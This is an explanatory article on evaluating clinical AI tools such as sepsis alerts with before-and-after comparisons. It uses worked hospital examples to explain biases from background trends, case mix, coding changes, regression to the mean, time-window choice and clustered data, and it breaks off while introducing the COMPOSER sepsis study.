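# Before-and-after evaluation of clinical AI, and what documents and interviews add

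## What a before-and-after comparison is and why hospitals use it

A before-and-after comparison compares patient outcomes from before and after a hospital introduces a system. Many researchers call it a pre-post study. Hospitals use it to evaluate many kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), including software that reads scans, warns that a patient is getting worse, or plans bed use. The comparison is inexpensive and tests the system in everyday use. Its weakness is that other changes over the same months can also affect outcomes.

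A hypothetical hospital admits 20,000 adults a year. On 1 January it switches on an alert that reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure and blood tests, and warns the ward nurse when the estimated risk of death passes a set level. That day is the go-live date, when staff begin to use the system's output in real care. In the year before go-live, 600 patients died (3.0%). In the year after, 540 of another 20,000 died (2.7%). The managers tell the board that the alert saved 60 lives.

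They cannot know that from these two figures. The alert's effect is the difference between the 540 deaths and the number of deaths there would have been among the same patients, in the same year, with the alert off. Evaluators call what would have happened without the system the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Suppose the number was 560, because the hospital had also hired more intensive-care nurses that winter. Then the alert prevented 20 deaths and the extra nurses prevented 40:

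observed change (−60) = effect of the alert (−20) + change that would have happened anyway (−40)

The hospital has measured only the left-hand side. The managers can read it as the effect of the alert only if they assume that the last term is zero. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* (Clarke, Conti and colleagues, 2019), a guide for clinicians and managers, advises evaluators to compare what they observe with what they would have expected without the intervention. Last year's death rate is one estimate of what to expect without the alert, but it is often a poor estimate.

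### Accuracy and effect on care

The death counts are evidence of whether care improves when staff use the alert. The hospital could separately check whether the model inside the alert predicts accurately, without changing anyone's care. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this, called silent deployment. The software runs on live patients and logs its warnings but hides them from anyone who makes decisions, so patients don't benefit at this stage. Evaluators later compare the warnings with what happened. If 100 patients died during the silent months and the software had flagged 80 of them, its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) is 80%.

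For a warning to save a life, a nurse has to notice it, believe it and call a doctor. The doctor then has to do something they would not have done anyway, and the treatment has to work. If the nurses were already worried about 75 of those 80 patients, even an accurate alert will change little. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA, warns that a model's accuracy on past records does not necessarily indicate how the tool will influence decisions in practice. It treats screen design and staff training as part of the intervention, because a poor interface can make a good model less effective.

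*Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* (Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues, 2024) separates the accuracy of radiology AI from its benefits using seven levels, adapted from a 1991 scheme for medical imaging. In its example of software for stroke care, the first level is whether the software processes brain scans reliably, and the second is whether it finds blocked arteries correctly. The next three are whether radiologists reach the diagnosis faster, whether more patients then have the clot removed, and whether those patients end up with less lasting brain damage. The last two are value for money and fit with the particular hospital. Researchers can test the first two levels on stored images. For effects on patients' health, Boverhof and colleagues point to randomised trials and cohort studies of the software in use.

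Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a successful alert can make its own model look less accurate. Suppose that in the silent months, when staff could not see the warnings, 30 of every 100 flagged patients died. Staff now see the warnings and treat those patients early, and only 15 die. On the hospital's accuracy report, 85 of every 100 warnings now look like false alarms, up from 70, although the model is unchanged and more patients survive.

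Much of the published research measures only accuracy. The review *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) covered 50 studies, of which 32 reported technical performance alone and only four reported mortality. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) appraised ten studies of AI in routine use. In one of them, a skin-imaging app separated melanomas from other lesions with a score of 0.960, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Every lesion went through the standard work-up anyway, so the study could not isolate any effect of the app on treatment. Two of the ten were trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit from the AI.

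### The groups that evaluators compare

The invented hospital has carried out a simple cohort study, which follows groups of patients who differ in an exposure that was not assigned at random. The second year's patients are the group exposed to the AI system, and the first year's are the unexposed group. Confounding occurs when another difference between the groups, such as the extra intensive-care nurses, also affects the outcome.

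A control group helps to separate the two influences. It is a set of patients, wards or hospitals without the AI, whose outcomes the evaluators measure over the same periods. Ruminski and colleagues had one when they studied CoMET, a display that shows an algorithm's estimate of how unstable a patient's heart and breathing are. According to the *Journal of Clinical Monitoring and Computing end of year summary 2019*, 34 patients in a surgical intensive care unit developed septic shock in the seven months before staff began to use the display, and 17 did in the seven months after. Patients in a medical intensive care unit, the control group, showed no similar change. This makes a cause common to both units less likely, but it does not rule out some other change in the surgical unit alone.

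In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients, wards or hospitals at random to get the AI or not. Clarke and colleagues explain that, with large enough numbers, the groups then resemble each other even in characteristics that nobody recorded. The control group's outcomes can therefore be used to estimate what would have happened to the AI group without the AI.

Textbooks and hospital studies use the term "before-and-after" in two ways. Guides to evaluation often reserve it for studies that measure the same people twice. *Before-and-after study* (2020), the UK government's guidance for makers of digital health products, gives the example of BlueIce, a phone app for young people who self-harm. Researchers assessed the same teenagers at the start and after 12 weeks of use, and found less anxiety and depression. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues,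 2020) likewise describes a pre-post comparison as one in which a cohort serves as its own control.

Studies of clinical AI usually compare successive groups of patients instead. The invented hospital had to do this because death can't be measured twice in the same patient, and most people who come in one year do not come back the next. Clarke and colleagues call comparisons of successive groups interrupted time series, but that method needs outcomes at many points in time so that the analyst can project the earlier trend forward, and the hospital has only one figure for each year.

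When a hospital measures the same people before and after a change, their fixed traits, such as sex or a lifelong illness, cancel out. When it compares one year's patients with different patients from the next year, those traits don't cancel out, so it also has to ask whether the second-year patients were younger or less ill to begin with.

### Where the advice comes from

Researchers have tended to recommend the design for clinical AI as a second best. Ben-Israel and colleagues published a systematic review of machine learning in patient care in 2020. According to *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021), Ben-Israel and colleagues suggested that evaluators may need to rely on cohort studies of outcomes before and after an AI system's introduction until a more suitable design exists. They accepted that such studies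 would be biased, but thought the results would at least give an estimate of how the system performs in clinical practice.

Morley and colleagues made this stopgap part of a larger framework. They searched three databases for work published between January 1970 and November 2020, which returned 6,228 results, and included 41 papers in their review. They sorted the advice in those papers into four stages, taking the first three from a 2002 scheme by Lisboa and adding the fourth themselves.

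| Stage | Main question | What evaluators look for |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Is this AI system the right solution to the problem? | A defined clinical problem, a map of the care pathway, outcomes named in advance |
| Validation | Did the developers design it in the right way? | Accuracy on held-back data, then on outside data, then on live data from several centres |
| Real-world evaluation | Is it working in the right way? | Outcomes before and after, adverse events, use by staff |
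| Post-market surveillance | Is it having the right kind of impact? | Repeated checks, reports of safety problems, a plan for removing the system |

The real-world stage takes place in routine care at a limited number of sites, before wider rollout. Morley and colleagues call it "exploratory" in their discussion and "definitive" in their checklist. They want evaluators to compare outcomes before and after the system is introduced, and to check whether it fits the way clinicians work, whether it changes their decisions, and whether its clinical knowledge is still current. They also want evaluators to find out how confident clinicians feel using it and whether the hospital can manage automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

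Their checklist adds a test of whether the outcomes in the final report match the ones the evaluators specified beforehand. The invented hospital's managers could easily fail this test. The checklist also includes an audit of adverse events before and after, a check on the whole care pathway, and a completed "cohort study or case study of impact". The stage ends with a published safety case, which explains, with evidence, how the organisation has managed the risks to patients.

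This advice has a narrower base than the size of the search might suggest. Of the 41 papers, 29 were reviews, and validation was the most common topic. Morley and colleagues found limited consensus on how to conduct the real-world stage, and they cite only Ben-Israel and colleagues for before-and-after cohort studies.

Other guides take a similar position, though. Park and colleagues at IBM modelled their phases on those of drug trials. They listed both before-and-after comparisons and randomised trials for the last two phases, and warned about factors that change over time. The UK government's guidance ranks randomised trials as more reliable, but suggests a before-and-after study where samples are small, randomisation is difficult or money is short. It also notes that NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to adopt, counted such studies as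 evidence of effectiveness for digital products that prevent, manage, treat or diagnose illness. A hospital or company that chose the design in 2020 therefore had official backing.

### Why hospitals choose the design

The invented hospital already records every admission and death on its wards, so an analyst can calculate the two percentages without recruiting patients. Clarke and colleagues note that in England, one national database covers all admissions, emergency attendances and outpatient appointments at NHS hospitals, and analysts can link it to death registrations to find patients who died after going home. Such records often go back many years, so a hospital that never planned a study can still construct its "before" period after the software is running.

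The same records can include measures other than deaths. For a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) lists time to antibiotics, volume of fluid given, mortality and length of stay in intensive care as measures to compare before and after deployment. Treatment times are especially useful because treatment comes between the warning and the outcome. If deaths fell but treatment did not change, it would be hard to attribute the fall to the alert.

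A randomised trial requires much more from a hospital than a before-and-after comparison does. Angus and colleagues observe that measuring a tool's effects on outcomes can cost more than developing the tool. They consider conventional randomised trials impractical as the default, given how fast developers produce new tools and how many uses each one has. Hospitals faced similar pressures before AI. *The American Society for Microbiology’s evidence-based laboratory medicine practice guidelines* (2025) cover rapid tests for bloodstream infection, and most of the 51 studies behind them used before-and-after designs. The reviewers found this unsurprising, given the price of the machines and the time needed to introduce new procedures across an organisation.

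Those infection studies typically counted every eligible patient, which is an advantage of the design besides saving money. Randomised trials often have strict entry criteria, which Boverhof and colleagues say limit how far the results apply elsewhere. A count of all admissions includes patients treated on the night shift, patients cared for by temporary nurses with no training on the alert, and patients with several illnesses at once, so it describes the service the hospital actually runs.

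Before-and-after comparisons are common because they are convenient. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) reviewed 21 studies, of which nine used this design and eight, including simulation studies, used some form of randomisation. But the design makes findings less credible. Jain and colleagues found two before-and-after studies among their ten and judged both to be at serious risk of bias, mainly because of confounding and change over time.

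### Why evaluators proposed documents and interviews

Two annual death totals cannot show a hospital why deaths fell or stayed level. If deaths fall, managers do not know whether nurses acted on the model's alerts. If deaths stay level, the model may have missed the high-risk patients, or it may have identified them and staff may have ignored the alerts. The UK government's guidance states that a study that finds no difference between the two periods is difficult to interpret, and suggests qualitative research to find out why. Its companion page, *Choose evaluation methods*, recommends such research for understanding the thoughts and experiences of users and others with a stake in the product.

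Morley and colleagues suggested case studies that combine in-depth interviews with documentary analysis, the systematic reading of records such as business cases, minutes and risk assessments. The aim was to understand the social and cultural limits of an AI system as well as its technical ones. They made the suggestion in a single sentence, said only that it "might also work well", and cited no study that had tried it.

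Clarke and colleagues argue that an impact evaluation can answer only a fraction of the questions worth asking, and that studying how staff carried out the change can answer much of the rest. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend interviews, surveys and observation to learn whether staff adopted the tool, how far they relied on it and what workarounds they invented, since all of these influence the measured effect. Angus and colleagues say that knowing how a tool worked helps other hospitals judge whether it would work for them.

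In the invented hospital, the minutes of a staffing committee could show when the extra nurses started work. The alert's specification might show that the hospital raised the warning threshold in June, so that the "after" year mixes two versions of the system. Documents and interviews would help the analyst decide what to check, though they would not give the managers the missing figure of 560 deaths. For example, if nurses on two wards say that they never opened the alert, the analyst can check the records to see whether deaths fell on those wards as well.

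## How a before-and-after comparison can mislead

The earlier example split the invented hospital's 60 fewer deaths into 20 that the alert prevented and 40 that extra intensive-care nurses prevented. Hospitals rarely change one thing at a time, so a fuller version of the example spreads the 40 over four causes. The observed change becomes a sum of five parts:

observed change = (effect on patients reached × share of patients reached) + background trend + change in case mix + change in recording + effect of other changes

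| Part | Change in deaths | What happened in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The alert | −20 | It prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 patients whose nurses use it, and nurses use it for half of the 20,000 |
| Background trend | −25 | Deaths were already falling by 25 a year |
| Case mix (the make-up of the patients by age, illness and severity) | +10 | The second year's patients were slightly sicker |
| Recording | −5 | Five dying patients moved to a hospice, so the hospital did not count their deaths |
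| Other changes | −20 | The hospital hired more intensive-care nurses |
| Total | −60 | |

The same sum, in deaths per 1,000 admissions, is −3 = (−2 × 0.5) − 1.25 + 0.5 − 0.25 − 1. Every term except the alert's own effect is a source of bias, meaning error that pushes the result in one direction no matter how many patients the hospital counts.

The effects of the alert and the new nurses can overlap. A warning does more good on a ward with enough nurses to answer it, so some of the 20 prevented deaths credited to the alert may also have depended on the new nurses. No calculation can divide those deaths between the two. Another hospital that bought the alert without hiring more nurses might see a smaller benefit.

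Much the same list applies to AI that has no direct role in patient care. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (2026) compared the pass rates human auditors gave to outpatient mental health services before and after the auditors had AI support. It names four reasons besides the AI support that the pass rates might change: better or worse documentation, changes in clinical practice, a different case mix, and new instructions to the auditors.

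### Partial use and the learning period

Suppose an alert would prevent 40 deaths a year if nurses used it for every patient, but they use it for only half, so it prevents 20. This effect, called dilution, can make a useful tool look weak.

An analyst can work out how often staff used the software's warnings from its log, if the log records who opened each warning and what they did next. Usage can be very low. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses at two Duke University hospitals ignored 86% of the warnings from a simple early-warning score. Many evaluators don't report this figure. In *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, Van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023) reviewed eight families of sepsis algorithms and found response rates for only three.

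An analyst might try to undo the dilution by dividing the observed change by the share reached. In the invented hospital, that gives −60 ÷ 0.5 = −120, three times the true figure of −40, because the division also doubles the fall of 40 deaths that had nothing to do with the alert. Comparing patients whose nurses used the alert with patients whose nurses did not is also risky, because nurses may pay more attention to warnings about patients who already look ill, and those patients are more likely to die whatever the nurses do.

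The share of patients reached usually changes over time as well. Suppose nurses use the alert for 20% of patients in the first three months, 40% in the next three and 70% in the last six. With 5,000 admissions every three months, the alert prevents 2 deaths in the first period, 4 in the second and 14 in the third. An evaluation that stopped after three months would almost certainly miss an effect of 2 fewer deaths among 5,000 patients. Clarke and colleagues describe a programme for high-risk patients whose care at first cost more than that of a comparison group and became consistently cheaper only after six months.

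Evaluators often leave out the learning period for this reason. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (2025), for example, excluded a four-month roll-out. The excluded months should also cover any preparation that changed care before the go-live date. In *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system*, staff followed the recommended steps of sepsis care more closely even before each phase of the project officially began, probably because they had helped to plan it. If the invented hospital trained its nurses in November and they became more watchful at once, part of the programme's benefit would be counted in the "before" year and the measured difference would shrink. The managers could use training dates and monthly usage figures to decide which months to exclude.

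### Background trend

In the three years before the alert, the invented hospital had 650, 625 and then 600 deaths, each year among 20,000 patients. If that decline had continued, there would have been 575 deaths the next year even without the alert. The 540 deaths that occurred were 35 fewer than that, compared with 60 fewer than the year before.

Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, compare such a trend to a rising tide that lifts every boat. They explain that these trends often coincide with evaluations because public attention to a problem, such as hospital infection, leads staff everywhere to work on it and also leads hospitals to adopt and test new tools. In one of their examples, the average hospital stay in the United States fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.0 days in 1999. If a hospital had installed a bed-planning tool in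 the middle of that decade, the tool could have seemed to shorten stays even if nobody used it.

A trend can also hide a benefit. If winters were getting harder and deaths were rising by 25 a year, the alert would have to prevent 25 deaths just to keep the total from rising.

Two figures, one from each period, can't reveal a trend. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* describes a study of bonuses for British family doctors that had data only from the month when the policy began and from two later dates, so readers could not tell whether care had already been improving. An ordinary statistical test does not correct for an existing trend. *Segmented Linear Regression Models for Assessing Change in Retrospective Studies in Healthcare* simulated a steady trend with an intervention that had no effect, and a test comparing the "before" and "after"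 figures gave p = 0.0002. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if chance alone were at work. The two periods did differ, but the test could not identify the cause.

Allowing for changes over time can even reverse the direction of an estimated effect. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* gives a maternity example, in which an intervention was meant to encourage a procedure to bring on labour. The odds that a woman received the procedure were 1.11 times as high after the intervention as before it, but 0.78 times as high once the analysis allowed for a rising trend. Neither figure was statistically significant.

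Chen and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence that can reveal a trend. Data from the whole health system are the strongest, followed by data showing that the hospitals in the study were improving before the intervention started, then interviews about staff motivation, and finally press articles and official reports. They devised the ranking for studies in which the control group also improved, but a hospital with no control group can look for the same evidence. The invented hospital can use its own earlier counts if it assumes that the decline would have continued at the same speed. It could test that assumption against national death rates for the year after go-live.

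### Case mix

Suppose that in the year before the alert, 16,000 of the hospital's patients were at low risk and 1% of them died, while 4,000 were at high risk and 11% of them died. That makes 160 + 440 = 600 deaths. The next year the hospital admits 15,900 low-risk patients and 4,100 high-risk patients. If the death rate in each group stayed the same, there would be 159 + 451 = 610 deaths, which is 10 more than the year before, because the hospital had 100 more high-risk patients and 100 fewer low-risk ones.

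The calculation is also the simplest form of adjustment. The analyst applies the first year's death rates to the second year's patients and compares the result, 610, with the 540 deaths that occurred. The adjusted fall is 70 deaths instead of 60. The unadjusted comparison understated the fall because the second year's patients were sicker. If a new clinic nearby had instead taken over some of the high-risk patients, the unadjusted comparison would have made the alert look more effective than it was.

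Age, diagnosis and blood tests on admission help to reveal a change in case mix. The timing of the tests matters because, if the alert leads doctors to treat patients sooner, it may improve the results by the third day. An analyst who adjusts for those later results would be comparing patients who are equally ill after the treatment has worked, which removes part of the benefit the hospital wants to measure.

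A change in case mix can also look like a background trend. *Trends in sepsis mortality over time in randomised sepsis trials* found that deaths among patients in trial control groups fell by 0.42% a year. The decline was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for how ill patients were at enrolment, so it may partly reflect trials enrolling less severely ill patients. An analyst who subtracts both the trend and the change in case mix may therefore subtract the same deaths twice.

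### Changes in how staff record the outcome

Sepsis alerts are especially prone to this problem, because a warning can prompt staff to write "sepsis" in the notes. Suppose the hospital recorded 1,000 sepsis patients in the year before the alert, and 150 of them died. The next year, the alert leads staff to record another 200 milder cases that they would previously have called pneumonia or a urine infection, and four of these 200 patients die.

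| | Recorded sepsis patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Year after, patients whom staff would have recorded anyway | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Year after, extra milder cases | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Year after, total | 1,200 | 154 | 12.8% |

The death rate has fallen from 15% to 12.8%, although the alert has not prevented any deaths. A manager who applied the old rate to all 1,200 patients would expect 180 deaths, see 154, and conclude that the alert had saved 26 lives. Four of the 154 deaths were among the milder cases. Similar patients died the year before too, but staff recorded them under another diagnosis.

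The death rate can also rise. If the alert led staff to recognise sepsis in 200 patients who were already close to death, and 60 of them died, the total would be 210 deaths among 1,200 patients. The rate would be 17.5%, and the alert would seem to have harmed people.

A jump in the number of recorded cases is the first warning sign. The analyst can then select patients in both years by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on what staff wrote down, such as particular blood results together with a course of antibiotics. In the invented hospital, such a rule would find 1,200 patients and 154 deaths in each year, and the apparent improvement would disappear. The alert must not affect which patients meet the rule. If it prompts doctors to order more blood tests, they will find more mild abnormalities, so the analyst should also check deaths among all patients with an infection.

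Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, compared death rates over time at two Boston hospitals among patients with a suspected infection and at least one failing organ. When they identified organ failure from discharge diagnosis codes, the death rate fell from 17.9% in 2005 to 14.7% in 2013. When they used fixed clinical criteria, such as two days on a ventilator or a set rise in creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), it barely changed, from 14.1% to 13.8%. Over those years, the hospitals began giving the kidney failure code to patients with smaller rises in creatinine.

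In England, new national guidance in April 2017 led hospitals to list sepsis as the main diagnosis more often. In *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports*, Atkin, Pankhurst and colleagues (2022) counted 71,400 such admissions in the year before the change and 179,760 in the year after. The death rate fell from 17.8% to 16.8%, then to 15.7% the following year, after a further change in the guidance. Atkin and colleagues could not prove the cause, but they thought it extremely likely that hospitals were now including less severe cases. A hospital that launched a sepsis alert in the spring of 2017 would have seen its sepsis death rate fall whether or not the alert worked.

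Adjusting for the patients' other recorded illnesses would have made the English figures more misleading. Their records listed more of the illnesses that raise the risk of death, so the group appeared slightly sicker while its death rate fell. Atkin and colleagues call this problem "case selection", meaning that the patients who received the label had changed in ways that the recorded illnesses did not capture.

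Some AI systems alter the records directly. AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study of a Texas cancer practice where the number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with a scribe. Even if the extra diagnoses are correct, they distort a comparison over time. Suppose a risk formula predicts 30 deaths among 1,000 patients from the old notes and 40 from the fuller new ones. If 30 patients die in both years, deaths go from matching the prediction to a quarter below it, and the hospital appears to have improved when only the notes have changed.

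The hospital missed the five deaths in the hospice because it counts only deaths on its own wards. This is a different recording problem, and the alert may have had nothing to do with where those patients went. Counting all deaths within 30 days of admission, using death registrations, would remove the error.

### Other changes at the same time

The new nurses prevented 20 deaths, as many as the alert did. Hospitals often change several things together on purpose, because the arrival of a new tool is a good time to introduce new training and a new protocol. Van der Vegt and colleagues judged that other measures against sepsis, including training staff to recognise and treat it, were a major source of bias in studies of sepsis algorithms. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) reports that an emergency department network redesigned its standard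 note template when it introduced an AI scribe, so a simple comparison of note-writing time would have mixed the effects of the two changes.

Events outside a hospital can also distort the comparison. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) evaluated an AI system in Korea. At one of the study hospitals, almost the whole "after" period overlapped with the national healthcare disruption of 2024.

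Before looking for such changes, the evaluators have to decide what they are evaluating. Training in how to answer the alert should be evaluated with the alert, but general training in sepsis care is harder to classify. The evaluators can count the effect of general training as a success if the managers want to know whether the whole programme worked, but they should exclude it if another hospital wants to know whether to buy the software.

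A list of everything that changed on the wards, with the date and place of each change, is the most useful evidence here. If the new nurses worked only in intensive care, the analyst could look at wards that had the alert but no new nurses. If both arrived on the same wards on the same day, the analyst could not separate their effects using the hospital's own death counts.

### Regression to the mean

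Hospitals tend to install a new tool where results are worst. An unusually bad year on a ward is often partly bad luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat itself, so the next year tends to be more ordinary. This is regression to the mean. If wards' results have a similar average and spread from one year to the next, an analyst can estimate its size:

expected next value = m + r(y − m)

Here m is the average for all wards, y is the chosen ward's current value, and r is the correlation between one year's results and the next. The correlation would be 1 if every ward kept its exact distance from the average, and 0 if this year's result gave no information about next year's.

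Suppose the average death rate on a hospital's wards is 6%, one ward is at 8%, and the correlation between wards' rates in consecutive years, r, is 0.5. The expected rate for that ward next year is 6 + 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 7%, so half of its excess should disappear even if the hospital changes nothing. If the hospital installs an alert there and the rate falls to 6.8%, the managers will see an improvement of 1.2 percentage points, of which 1 point was expected without the alert. On a ward with 1,000 patients a year, they would credit the alert with saving 12 lives when the best estimate is 2.

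The bias is reversed for a ward that has just had a very good year. With the same average and correlation, we would expect a ward at 4% to rise to 5%, and an alert installed there could look harmful. The invented hospital as a whole did not have this problem, because its 600 deaths were similar to the 650 and 625 in the previous two years.

This formula follows from equations in Linden (2013), *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, which also shows how strong the effect can be without any intervention. In a health plan's records, the most expensive fifth of patients with heart or lung disease cost an average of about $20,000 to $27,000 each in one year, depending on the disease. The next year, the same patients cost an average of about $7,000 to $10,000 each, although the plan had no programme for them. Regression to the mean could also explain 35% to 48% of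 the apparent improvement in readmissions at US hospitals that faced a financial incentive, depending on the condition, according to *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*.

Choosing a ward on its average over several earlier years reduces the bias, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Linden divides the variation due to year-to-year luck by the number of years averaged. In the example, luck accounts for half of the variation in a single year's results. With a three-year average, luck contributes 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.167 against a stable part of 0.5, so it makes up a quarter of the total. A ward with a three-year average of 8% should therefore move a quarter of the way back to the overall average, to 7.5%.

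The formula requires results with a roughly bell-shaped distribution and can understate the problem when they lack one. Linden tried it on 34 untreated people with low scores for physical health. The formula predicted that their average score would rise by 3.4 points, but the score rose by 8.3. Death rates on small wards are often lopsided as well, with many low values and a few very high ones, so an analyst should treat the correction as approximate.

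### Choosing the time windows afterwards

The invented hospital's deaths vary with the season:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 160 | 140 | 135 | 165 | 600 |
| After the alert | 145 | 125 | 120 | 150 | 540 |

Over the full year, deaths fell by 10%. An analyst who has seen the table could set aside January to March as a learning period and compare the last three months before the alert (165 deaths) with the first three months of settled use (125 deaths), which gives a fall of 24%. Each choice sounds reasonable, but the analyst is now comparing autumn and early winter with spring.

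Even without seasonal effects, being able to choose among time windows makes a "significant" result more likely to arise by chance. Suppose an analyst can compare 3, 6 or 12 months on each side of the go-live date and can leave out 0, 1 or 2 months for learning. That makes nine possible comparisons. If the alert does nothing and each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result, nine independent comparisons would have a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of producing at least one. These nine overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5%, and readers can't tell this from a report that contains only the best of the nine.

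No single window length is right for every study. *Segmented Linear Regression Models* points out that a narrow window around the change does not remove a trend and discards much of the data, while a long window includes more outside events. Evaluators can record their windows and reasons before looking at the outcomes. They can also report results for other windows as a check. The Korean evaluation did this for the transition period, and its main results kept the same direction under other definitions of that period.

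### Bias and chance

Even without these biases, the drop from 600 to 540 deaths could be due to chance. Analysts express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If chance were the only source of error, 95 of every 100 such intervals would contain the true value. For the invented hospital, the interval around 60 fewer deaths runs from 125 fewer to 5 more.

Now suppose that ten identical hospitals with the same alert and the same biases pool their records. They count 6,000 deaths among 200,000 patients before the alert and 5,400 among 200,000 after. The estimate is still 60 fewer deaths per hospital, but the interval is much narrower, from 81 fewer to 39 fewer, and no longer includes the alert's true effect of 20 fewer deaths. Adding patients made the estimate more precise but no closer to the true effect. The narrow interval is a good estimate of how much deaths changed between the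 two years, but it doesn't account for the trend, the nurses or the hospice.

These intervals are also too narrow to reflect chance variation, because they treat each patient as independent. Patients on a ward in the same month share the same staff, bed shortages and influenza outbreak. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, explain that changes in staff or policy make patients in one unit and period more like each other than like patients from another period. If a bad month raises everyone's risk, the hundredth patient that month adds less information than the first.

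The design effect measures how much this sharing inflates the variance, the square of the usual measure of chance error:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)c

Here n is the number of patients per month, v is the variance of one patient's outcome, and c is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients in the same month. The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the n outcomes. Each outcome contributes its variance v, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance cv. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the month's average, (v ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)c]. The first factor is the variance the average would have if outcomes were independent, and the second is the design effect.

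With 100 patients a month and c = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99. The variance almost doubles, so 100 patients carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be 1.41 times as wide (the square root of 1.99) as it would be if the patients were independent. With 1,000 patients a month, the design effect is 10.99, and they carry about as much information as 91 independent patients. One month can never provide more information than 1 ÷ c, or 100, independent patients would, so beyond that limit the hospital needs data from more months.

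The correlation for deaths is probably smaller than 0.01. Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials*, studied intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. For most groups of patients, the correlation between two people treated in the same unit in the same two months was 0.01 to 0.02. Most of that came from lasting differences between units, which cancel when an evaluator compares a unit with itself. From their figures, the part specific to a two-month period is about 0.002 at most. Their models also removed any swing that affected all the units at once, such as a bad influenza season. A hospital without a control group is exposed to those swings too, so its value may be higher.

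Even a small correlation matters when a hospital has many patients. The invented hospital admits about 1,667 a month. If the correlation c were 0.002, the design effect would be 4.3, and the interval around 60 fewer deaths would widen to between 196 fewer and 76 more. An analyst who ignored the correlation would report an interval that was far too narrow. Unlike the nurses' effect, these monthly swings tend to even out as the hospital collects more months of data.

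### What adjustment can and cannot correct

Evaluators often report adjusting for differences between patients. They may compare observed deaths with expected deaths, match each "after" patient to a similar "before" patient, or use regression to estimate the difference between periods among patients with the same recorded characteristics. These methods can reduce bias from a change in case mix, but, as Clarke and colleagues stress, only for characteristics that someone recorded. If the "after" patients were frailer and nobody recorded their frailty, that bias remains.

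Adjusting for age and illness does not remove a background trend, because a 70-year-old with pneumonia may have a better chance of surviving this year than an identical patient had last year. It also cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of the new nurses, because every patient in the second year had both and every patient in the first year had neither. If the hospital had introduced them on different dates or in different wards, an analyst could begin to separate their effects, which is the reason to use control groups and longer series of data.

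Adjusting for differences between patients cannot correct a bad choice of time windows. It also does little about regression to the mean, because a ward that had an unlucky year may have had patients much like those on other wards. One of Linden's remedies is to match the treated group with an untreated group that had equally extreme results beforehand. When recording has changed, adjustment can increase the bias, as in the English sepsis figures.

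Correcting a single bias can move the result further from the truth. In the invented hospital, the alert saved 20 lives, but the apparent saving was 60. A sound adjustment for case mix raised that figure to 70. The sicker patients had partly offset the errors that favoured the alert, and the adjustment removed that offset but left the errors in place.

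## Studies without a control group: sepsis, hospital infection and colonoscopy

Four published studies give enough detail to judge which of these biases are likely and how large they might be. Two reported fewer deaths after a sepsis alert went live. One found no clear change in infections after a hospital used AI to guide prevention. The fourth reported that doctors who had grown used to AI detected growths in the bowel less often when they worked without it.

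### A forecast of deaths without the alert

COMPOSER is a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego that predicts every hour whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. On 7 December 2022 the university's health system switched it on in both of its emergency departments, one at a specialist academic hospital and the other at a "safety net" hospital, which treats many poor or uninsured patients. When a nurse opened the record of a patient with a high score, an alert appeared, listing the main factors behind the score. The nurse could answer that they suspected no infection, that tests or treatment were already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed 5.9% of alerts without answering.

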